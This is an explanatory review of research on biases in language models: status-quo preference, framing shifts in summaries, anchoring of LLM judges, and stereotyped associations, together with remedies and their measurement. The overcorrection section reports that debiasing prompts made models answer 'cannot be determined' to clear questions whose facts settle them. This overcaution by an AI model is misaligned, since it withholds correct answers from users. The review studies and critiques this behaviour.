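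ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, each involving a plan with a trade-off. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and at each size they presented the plan once as new and once as already existing. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation.

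ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were on average 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two overall percentages, 70% and 34%, give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). Averaging over scenarios with very different levels of support can shrink an odds ratio, which may explain the difference. The percentages are easier to interpret.

These results seem to conflict with two earlier ones. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested tended to prefer change, and Jhang found no confirmed effect when a prompt labelled an option as the status quo but said that the label was random. The studies used different models and questions, so they may not be comparable. But an existing policy carries some information that a random label lacks. Someone once judged it worth adopting, people may have planned around it, and repealing it has drawbacks. Models may be responding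 to this. The shift could still be too large, but the correct shift isn't obviously zero.

Part of the pattern could also come from a habit of answering "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models tended to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". A chatbot with this habit would reject both the new turbine pause and the repeal of an existing one, and so appear to favour the status quo. Asking whether to *keep* the existing policy would separate the two explanations, because the habit would then lead the chatbot to reject that policy.

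The effect also varied by subject. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. The old car is also relevant to the advice, since its owner may already have a charger at home.

In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes advises users to ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This brings in arguments the first answer may have left out, but it also pushes the model in one direction. For a more neutral prompt, users could describe both options without saying which is in force and ask for the case for each. If changing the policy would cost money or disrupt people's plans, the prompt should include this explicitly.

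### Framing that models add to summaries

Balancing the question helps less if a model has already changed the tone of the material in the prompt. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that model-written summaries differed in sentiment from the original text in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models they tested.

Such changes can affect what people decide. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, although the university describes readers of summaries as 32% more likely to buy.

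That increase does not apply to summaries in general, because the researchers chose ones that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models each made this kind of change in about 4% of product reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less inclined to buy.

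The measurement can also count labelling errors as changes. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change whenever the labels differed. In a check against the star ratings of 500 reviews, it was right 92% of the time. If its errors on an original and its summary were independent, it would give different labels to about 15% of faithful pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15). Three of the four models in the earlier version had rates between 14.5% and 16% on product reviews. The errors are probably correlated, which would lower the false rate, but checking this requires a control, such as summaries that people have confirmed to be faithful. Labelling errors are a less plausible explanation for the higher rates of two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which were 27.8% and 26.5% on reviews and above 40% on news interviews.

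One peer reviewer objected that a shift in tone or emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the writer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair overseeing the peer reviews accepted the first point but not the second, because if every part of an interview mattered equally, there would be no reason to summarise it. The rate for product reviews is therefore more meaningful than the rate for interviews.

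The team tried 18 remedies for framing and other faults, and none worked across all models and tasks. The detailed results in the earlier version show only small gains on framing. For Llama-3-8B, the best method on product reviews made negative words less likely as the model wrote. It reduced the share of summaries that changed the review's sentiment from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share that leaned too heavily on the start of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Suppressing negative words could also make a critical review sound favourable. A prompt telling the model not to alter the text's sentiment raised the rate of sentiment changes slightly on reviews, to 15.2%, and lowered it slightly on interviews, from 21.9% to 21.0%.

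Keeping the source's own words may be more promising. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a method for summarizing news that retains an article's morally charged terms, which carry the journalist's judgment of events. The method preserved these terms better than existing approaches without lowering the overall quality of the summary. A balanced prompt does the opposite to a default rate, but the two are compatible. A system preparing material for a decision can give the figures from both sides and still report, in the reviewer's own words, that the reviewer was disappointed.

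## Reducing anchoring by removing or offsetting the number

The most dependable remedy for anchoring is to keep the model from seeing the number. Most of the alternatives that researchers have tried work poorly. Adding a second figure does not neutralize a number from an unrelated contract in the way that adding the repayment rate can balance a default rate. But deletion has a drawback, because many numbers in a prompt are evidence that the model should use.

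### The anchoring index

The usual measure of anchoring compares a model's estimates after a high number and after a low one. Jhang uses a version with natural logarithms:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7, which are 1.5 times too high and 1.5 times too low. If the model answers 110 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, the index is ln(110/90) / ln(150/66.7) = 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25. An index of 0 means the model gave the same estimate after both anchors. An index of 1 means the ratio between the estimates equals the ratio between the anchors. The index can also be read as the weight the model gives the anchor, since a model that averaged the two on a logarithmic scale, with a quarter of the weight on the anchor and the rest on its own estimate, would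 score 0.25.

Older studies divide the plain difference between the estimates by that between the anchors. In this example the result is nearly the same (20/83.3 = 0.24), but the two formulas give different results when the anchors are far apart. After anchors of 10 and 1,000, answers of 50 and 200 score 0.30 with logarithms and 0.15 without.

Neither formula uses the answer the model gives when the prompt contains no number. Estimates of 121 and 99 also score 0.25, even though nearly all of the pull came from the high anchor. This matters because *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more susceptible to high anchors than to low ones. A tester should therefore ask each question a third time with no number in it.

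If a model exposes its probabilities, the tester can measure the shift without sampling answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) told six small open models that a roulette wheel had landed on a low or a high number, asked them about United Nations membership, and had them score every answer from 0% to 100%. The shift is the difference between the probability-weighted average answers after the low and high numbers. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo left the best-known question of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman's on African countries in the UN, out of the overall ranking because it might have been in the models' training data.

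### Random numbers and numbers offered as evidence

In the test described earlier, Jhang asked models 50 factual questions and gave them wrong numbers from a random or a supposedly reliable source. The table shows the index for each source when the models answered directly.

| Model | Random number | "Reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
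| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 |

We can conclude little from the last two rows because their intervals are so wide (from −0.94 to +0.98 for gpt-oss-120b's response to random numbers). In the first two rows, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 gave almost no weight to a random number but nearly half the weight to one described as reliable. That made their answers worse here because the number was always wrong, but a model has no way to detect that a source described as reliable is mistaken. For developers who use these models on factual questions, a wrong figure described as reliable is probably a bigger danger than a random one.

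The scores for random numbers may be low partly because the models could already recall many of the answers. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol recalled the true value for 80% of the estimates it gave without an anchor, and Sonnet 5.5 for 70%. Jhang therefore ran no formal anchoring tests on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training* found that anchors affect models less when the models are confident, whether or not they are right. A test built on familiar facts will therefore understate anchoring in sales forecasts or budgets, where the model has no stored answer. Kraishan tested seven models on business decisions of that sort and found anchoring in all of them.

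Jhang also tried asking the models for several weighted estimates. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, but both changes could be noise.

### Deleting the number

Anchors often enter the prompt through the surrounding software. In many systems, an LLM judge scores a text, a model revises it, and the judge scores the revision with the earlier score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, using a 0-to-5 scale with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another also included a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, since a text that passed would not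 be sent back for revision.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given the extra lines. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

Deleting the lines makes the second prompt identical to the first, so it necessarily removes the whole effect, and it saves tokens. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this the direct safeguard, though they did not test it as a separate remedy. Deleting only the score might not be enough. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average was 5.00 with no extra lines, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with all the lines. Some of the drop came from the word "revision", and the attempt number may have contributed too.

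The number must also be deleted from earlier turns, since many anchoring tests put it in a preceding question ("Is it higher or lower than 2500?").

An earlier score can be informative, so a developer may want to keep it. The judge can score the text without seeing the old score, and software can then average the two. The same approach works for an outside estimate, using a weight that someone can inspect and change. If the model's own answer is 100 and the reference source's is 150, a developer who gives the source 40% of the weight can calculate the weighted geometric mean as 100 × 1.5^0.4, or about 118.

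### Telling the model to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues compared two prompt remedies by having GPT-4.1 score a single summary 1,500 times. One required the model to analyse the text step by step against each criterion. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions. For each prompt, they made 100 calls without the extra lines and 400 with them, spread over earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

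| Prompt | Average without extra lines | Average with them | Shift | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 515 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 606 (+17.7%) |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 546 (+6.2%) |

Neither remedy reduced the shift, and the step-by-step analysis made it about 50% larger. The warning raised the average score for prompts with the extra lines from 3.817 to 4.043, but it raised the scores for prompts without them by slightly more. An engineer who had rerun only the prompts with the extra lines would have wrongly concluded that the warning had undone half of the shift.

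The warning did stop the new score from depending on the earlier one. Under the ordinary prompt, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points, compared with −0.01 under the warning. An anchoring index calculated from a high and a low earlier score would therefore have shown no anchoring, even though the judge still marked the text almost half a point too low. Perhaps the warning removed the effect of the number but left the effect of the word "revision" intact. The experiment can't separate the two.

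The warning did better when the judge had to pick a category, although it didn't fully remove the influence of an earlier label. Infobip, the messaging company where the researchers work, supplied 441 messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the agreed campaign, or prohibited. On 219 of these, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt and from 68.0% to 62.6% with step-by-step analysis, but stayed at 74.4% with the warning. An older classifier had mislabelled the other 222. Seeing the old label cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3% with the ordinary prompt, and from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning.

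An older experiment, in Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), had more discouraging results. They took questions from a forecasting game and added a low or a high prediction from a named expert. On one question, the two predictions were 16 apart, and GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.3. With an instruction to ignore the expert, they differed by 15.6. Results on the other 11 questions with expert predictions were mostly similar. The model at least failed to follow the instruction, though relying on an expert's prediction is not obviously a bias.

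### Why studies disagree about reasoning

Lou and Sun also asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to set out general principles first, or to reflect on their answer and correct it. None of these instructions reliably reduced the influence of the expert's prediction.

A year later, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions that first ask for a comparison with a number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Another 40 questions follow an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. They asked most of the 11 models each version of each question 100 times. On the first set, the average index, calculated without logarithms, was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for GPT-4o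 and 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B. Over both sets, the two reasoning models were anchored on the smallest share of questions. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied price negotiations between models in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, and according to Jhang's summary, reasoning models were less anchored there too.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Lou and Sun changed the prompt given to one model, whereas SynAnchors compared different models, and its two reasoning models were also among the largest and most capable. Those two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored on 22% and 25% of questions, only slightly less than the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, at 27%. The smallest Qwen model was anchored on 60%, so most of the range has little to do with reasoning. When Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related models that do not reason, the advantage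 disappeared.

The questions also differed. A model can recall or work out facts about Norway, and reasoning may make it more confident in its own figure and so less influenced by the anchor. It has little other evidence about next Sunday's temperature, so careful reasoning might well lead it to treat the expert's number as the best evidence available.

SynAnchors also tested reasoning prompts on two small models. Telling the models to set out their own standard for judging the question before answering lowered the share of comparison questions with a clear anchoring effect from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. On questions with an unrelated number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. A plain request to think carefully slightly increased overall anchoring in both models. Asking them to improve their answer in a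 second turn also increased it in both, from 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The rise on the unrelated numbers may be partly an artefact. For those questions, Huang, Bie and colleagues measured the average relative difference between pairs of separately sampled answers, so ordinary variation counted as anchoring. A model that answered 8 half the time and 12 the other half, regardless of the slot machine, would score 0.21, just above their threshold of 0.2. Only a significance test would then keep it from being classed as anchored. If the reasoning prompt made answers more variable, it would have pushed more questions over the threshold.

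### Restating the number

Kraishan's instruction to restate every number before answering adds only one line to the prompt. The five anchoring items, from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, ask for a percentage, so the average anchoring score of +0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points. Restating the numbers reduced that shift by only 1.5 points.

The reduction ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 points across the five items, and five of the seven models showed it. DeepSeek-V3 moved the other way. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .057). Kraishan's test statistic implies a 95% interval, across items, from a reduction of about 3.1 points to an increase of less than 0.1. Five items are therefore too few to show that restating works at all, but the interval suggests that it doesn't work very well, because even a 3.1-point reduction would leave four-fifths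 of the anchoring in place (assuming these five items are typical).

If the true effect were as large and consistent as it appeared, testing about eight items would give a good chance of confirming it. A better experiment would use many more, because effects that look promising in small samples tend to shrink in larger ones.

### Supplying a second number

When a number has to stay in the prompt, a developer can try to offset it with another number. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both experts' predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, one prediction was higher than the answer GPT-4 gave without them and the other was lower, and its answer barely changed. On one of these questions, it went from 68 to 68.5. On the other four, both predictions were on the same side of the original answer, and the new answer moved toward them. One went from 16 to 22 and another from 6 to 10.

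The method therefore depends on placing the numbers correctly, which requires knowing roughly what the model would answer without an anchor. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model without any number, which makes the balanced prompt unnecessary.

Asking separately with a high and a low anchor and averaging the answers has a similar weakness, because the errors cancel only if the two anchors shift the estimate by about the same amount. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that high and low anchors act through largely shared pathways inside small Qwen and Llama models, but the shifts can still be unequal. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 90 have a geometric mean of 99.5, while estimates of 121 and 99, from a model that responds more to high anchors, have a geometric mean of 109.

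Offsetting the number is more useful than removing it when the number is part of the problem, such as a supplier's asking price in a negotiation. The buyer can't leave that price out of the prompt, but can add what comparable suppliers charge, from the cheapest to the most expensive. Those figures would belong in the prompt even without the risk of anchoring.

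## Reducing stereotyped associations

A person's gender or race is harder to remove from a prompt than a stray number. The number appears in one place, where a program can find and delete it, but a name, a pronoun or a college can each reveal gender or race. The resulting bias is also harder to detect. Developers train chat models to reject stereotypes, and many models do so reliably when asked about a stereotype directly, but the same models may still follow it when they assign roles or pair words.

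*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people" but still tends to assign roles by gender stereotype. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, who were running two workshops, and choose which of them should lead each one. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the workshop on weddings and Ben the one on management. When the researchers asked it to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none.

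The prompt contains no information about who is better qualified, so an unbiased model would assign each workshop to each person about half the time over many repetitions.

### Word-association tests

Psychologists measure similar associations in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which participants sort words and pictures by pressing one of two keys. Many people, for example, sort faster when men's names share a key with career words rather than with family words. Researchers still disagree about what such differences indicate about a person's attitudes.

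Language models have no reaction times to compare, so Bai and colleagues gave them a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and asked them to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia, plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each *name* received, which would give 0.35. The paper's own worked example uses the simpler version, and so do Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.)

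Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more bias. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, the maximum bias score. But "black" also has negative uses unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when the test used typical surnames instead of colours, so the colour version probably overstates the bias a model would show towards applicants.

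A word list matters mainly if it predicts decisions. For GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, so its word list was still in the context when it made the decision, which may have strengthened the link. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions.

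Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, came closer to the original IAT by counting reasoning tokens instead of seconds. They told a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then asked it to classify one name, such as Steve. The instruction determines the right answer in both cases. The test measures how many more reasoning tokens the model uses when the instruction goes against the stereotype.

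In the September 2025 version of the preprint, o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction contradicted the usual association, with a clear difference in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it for flowers and insects, weapons and instruments, and young and old people, but used more tokens on the stereotyped version of the race and gender tests. It also mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name in 16% of its reasoning, so it sometimes recognised the test.

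A model may use extra tokens simply to double-check an odd instruction, such as "always categorise flowers as unpleasant", which is unfair to no one, so extra tokens don't amount to a biased answer. Refusals are more informative because they change what the user receives. Almost all of them came in the tests on race. Of o3-mini's 761 refusals, 85% came when the instruction went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's 2,756 came when the instruction followed it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison, and including them raised o3-mini's scores on race. Such tests should therefore count refusals separately for each version of the prompt.

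### BBQ's ambiguous and clear questions

The benchmark most often used to test remedies is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, introduced in *BBQ* (2021). It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions with three options, one of which is a form of "cannot be determined". Here is an example in the same style:

- *Ambiguous:* A boy and a girl took a maths test. Who did badly?
- *Clear:* A boy and a girl took a maths test. The girl got the top mark and the boy failed. Who did badly?

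The right answer is "cannot be determined" for the ambiguous question and "the boy" for the clear one. Other clear questions reverse the facts, so the right answer matches the stereotype.

For clear questions, the bias score is

*s* = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "cannot be determined") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the final score is *s* multiplied by (1 − accuracy), so a model that rarely guesses scores near zero. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly says "cannot be determined" 80 times, gives the stereotyped answer 14 times and gives the opposite answer 6 times. Then *s* = 2 × 14/20 − 1 = 0.4, and the final score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. With three options, the final score always equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones (here, 14% − 6%).

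Some papers calculate the ambiguous score differently. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies *s* from the clear questions by the error rate on the ambiguous ones. Without debiasing, Mistral-7B gave stereotyped answers to 38.2% of ambiguous questions and opposite answers to 26.0%, a difference of 12.3 points before rounding, but its score under this method was only 3.0 on a scale to 100. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the papers all use BBQ.

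Both calculations exclude answers of "cannot be determined" from the score for clear questions. For example, a test might have 100 clear questions, half of which have a right answer that fits the stereotype. A model that correctly answers 20 from each half and says "cannot be determined" to the other 60 scores 0, even though it failed to answer most of the questions. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the benchmark, takes accuracy on clear questions where the facts fit the stereotype and subtracts accuracy on those where the facts contradict it. The same model would also score 0 on this measure (40% − 40%), which is why *KoBBQ* recommends reading bias and accuracy together.

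The ambiguous half of BBQ is now too easy to reveal much about strong models. GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous questions that Bai and colleagues gave it correctly, but in another task it still followed a gender stereotype by assigning Ben to management.

### Swapping names

For a particular application, such as screening job candidates, the most relevant test is usually a name swap. The tester changes only the name and any matching pronouns in real files, then compares the decisions. Names are imperfect proxies for race and gender, as *BBQ* warns, since they can also suggest age, class or country of birth. Any of these could explain a gap in decisions between a single pair of names. The evidence is stronger if the tester uses many names for each group and the gap appears across most of them.

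The test should also match how the application presents its cases. Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 more biased when it divided two roles between two people than when it answered yes or no about one person. For example, when asked about female students alone, it supported their studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. A developer might conclude that assessing candidates one at a time is itself a remedy.

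The averages in the paper suggest that it is only a partial one. GPT-4 agreed to favourable assignments at similar rates for marginalised and other people (0.97 and 0.93, apparently as shares of "yes" answers), but it agreed to unfavourable assignments much more often for marginalised people (0.85 compared with 0.59). A test limited to promotions or scholarships would not have shown this gap, which is another reason to test both positive and negative wordings, as with framing disparity.

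### Hiding names and other cues

A model cannot respond to an applicant's race or gender if the prompt contains no information about them. Masking this information takes little effort, and a program can do much of it by replacing names with codes and pronouns with "they". The masking must remove every direct cue, including the pronouns that GPT-4.1 often left in when it wrote its own blinded prompts.

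Less direct cues, or proxies, are harder to catch. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women, and 20% of the women but only 2% of the men mention playing netball. The probability that a masked application mentioning netball comes from a woman is then 20/(20 + 2), or 91%. Weak clues can also combine into strong evidence. If a career break and a particular degree are each three times as common among women, and are otherwise unrelated, an application with both has 9:1 odds of coming from a woman, a probability of 90%. Proxies can affect the model's output even if it doesn't explicitly work out the applicant's gender, because it may have learned an association with the proxy itself.

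A developer can check for proxies by asking a separate model to guess the hidden trait from the masked files. If it guesses much better than someone who knows only the proportions in the applicant pool, the files still contain usable clues. To find out whether those clues affect decisions, the developer can run another paired test that changes only the suspected proxy, such as replacing netball with basketball.

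Deleting every proxy can remove evidence of merit. An applicant who captained a women's rugby team has shown leadership, and cutting that line would penalise her. Changing it to "captained a university sports team" keeps the evidence and removes most of the clue to her gender. Generalising is harder for some proxies, such as a degree from a women's college, because a vaguer description may lose detail about the applicant's education that an employer legitimately wants.

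Masking, like the blinded prompts described earlier, is unsuitable when the hidden trait is relevant, as sex is for many diagnoses. Similarly, Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's text.

### Instructions and overcorrection

When the cue has to stay in the prompt, the simplest remedy is to tell the model not to rely on stereotypes. This looks very effective on ambiguous questions, but it has a drawback on clear ones.

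Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on BBQ. They added a short phrase about avoiding bias, requested step-by-step reasoning aimed at avoiding bias, or had the model reconsider its first answer. The table shows some of their results as percentages, except for the bias score, whose maximum is 100.

| Model and remedy | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | "Cannot be determined", clear | Bias score, clear |
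|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, none | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, second pass | 87.4 | 64.7 | 30.9 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, short phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 3.1 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo became nearly perfect on ambiguous questions, and its bias score on clear ones fell slightly. But it also began to answer "cannot be determined" to about one in five clear questions that it had previously answered. In the maths example, the model replies that nobody can tell who did badly, even though the prompt states that the boy failed. The bias score does not reflect this overcorrection. In an extreme case, Mistral-7B declined to choose on more than three-quarters of the clear questions after the short phrase, and its bias score still improved.

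The researchers then removed the "cannot be determined" option. Without a remedy, Mistral-7B picked the stereotyped answer to 57.3% of the ambiguous questions and the opposite answer to 41.6%. With step-by-step reasoning, the shares were nearly equal, at 49.1% and 47.6%. However, wrong answers to clear questions rose from 12.0% to 32.7%, so the nearly even split may reflect more random answers rather than less bias.

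A separate test by Yang and colleagues suggests one reason for the caution. They gave models a question with its answer and asked whether the answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat detected biased answers well, but it also flagged over 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. It seems to have reacted to the mention of a social group, whether or not the answer followed from the facts. If so, an instruction to avoid bias would make such a model cautious about any question that mentions a group.

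These models are old, and newer ones are better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. But Yang and colleagues saw similar evasion on another benchmark in two models newer than GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. A better instruction might address both errors by asking the model to answer "cannot be determined" when the facts don't settle the question and to follow the facts when they do, even if the answer matches a stereotype. It would need testing on both halves of BBQ.

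### Where longer reasoning helps

Kraishan found no general benefit from more reasoning for anchoring and framing, but stereotypes are a partial exception. Apsel and Jones gave the word-association test to four model families with and without reasoning, with 50 runs for each of 15 stereotypes. The scores are averages over all the stereotypes.

| Standard model | How reasoning was added | Score without | Score with |
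|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Replaced by o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Setting switched on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Setting switched on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Bias was more than two-thirds lower with reasoning in the GPT and Claude pairs, but hardly changed in the other two. The Claude result is more convincing because the same model ran with reasoning on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so their training could account for some of the difference. Jia and colleagues tested ten models and found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. Both studies' findings could hold if the benefit of reasoning depends on the model.

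The effect also varied by stereotype. It was largest for associations between race and guilt, followed by those between gender and career. It was close to zero for skin tone and body weight, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. (Apsel and Jones's tests for single stereotypes treat 200 runs from four models as independent observations, so they say little about how other models would behave.)

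A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear with negative or positive words, as in "cause damage" and "restore peace". The models rated both kinds of word as about equally neutral, but in the association test they tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model family.

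Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets some models apply values they learned in training, which cover social stereotypes but not associations between verbs and the words they usually appear with. Lee and Lai's analysis fits this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning discussed the task's connection to bias in 88% of cases, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. If this explanation is right, reasoning will help least with associations that developers did not think to train against, such as those attached to a hobby or a regional accent.

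Reasoning models may score lower on this task because they recognise it as a bias test. A list that mixes "Julia" and "Ben" with career and family words is easy to spot, and a model with time to reason can balance its answers on purpose. An ordinary personnel file contains no such clue, and Apsel and Jones accept that reasoning models may still show bias outside this task. A developer who hopes to rely on reasoning should therefore run a name swap on real cases, with reasoning on and off.

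### Guided revision

A model can also answer first and then revise its answer by a set procedure. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five such procedures from research on reducing prejudice in people, mainly a 2012 training programme that treats prejudice as a habit. They wrote each one as three steps.

| Procedure | Steps for the model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Identify the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong, replace it with a fairer reading |
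| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Identify the stereotype, imagine someone who defies it, add concrete details |
| Individuation | Attend to the person instead of the group, gather details about them, adjust the judgment |
| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, describe what they might think or feel, use this in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, use it to question the stereotype |

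For the claim that women are too emotional to lead, stereotype replacement ends with the statement that leadership depends on skills, experience and judgment, not gender. Counter-stereotypical imaging uses the example of Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand.

The researchers gave the model the procedures in three ways. In *Show*, the prompt describes a procedure and can include a worked example. In *Train*, they finetuned the model on 500 biased statements with step-by-step corrections, written by Llama-3.3-70B, and 100 general examples. In *Revise*, the model answers freely, then applies the steps to its own answer in a second pass. They also combined *Train* with each of the other two.

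They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B on five benchmarks. Besides BBQ, these were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and WinoBias and WinoGender, which test whether it links pronouns to jobs by gender. On each benchmark, they ranked their methods and 11 earlier ones by distance from an unbiased score, then averaged the ranks.

Revision contributed most. Revise alone and Revise combined with Train ranked in the top two on all three models. The combination came first on Llama-3.1-8B, and Revise alone came first on the other two, so finetuning is not essential. Train alone gave smaller and less consistent gains. Show did well when the prompt only described the procedure, and adding a worked example did not reliably help. The method also reduced some kinds of bias absent from its training data.

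The five procedures performed about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B, so it is doubtful that the particular psychology behind each one matters much. They may work because they all make the model write out an alternative to the stereotype before giving its final answer. Guided revision also ranked above Self-Debias, a method from the same line of work as the second pass that Yang and colleagues tested, so its structure seems to help more than simply asking the model to reconsider. The earlier methods came closer to guided revision on the 70-billion-parameter model.

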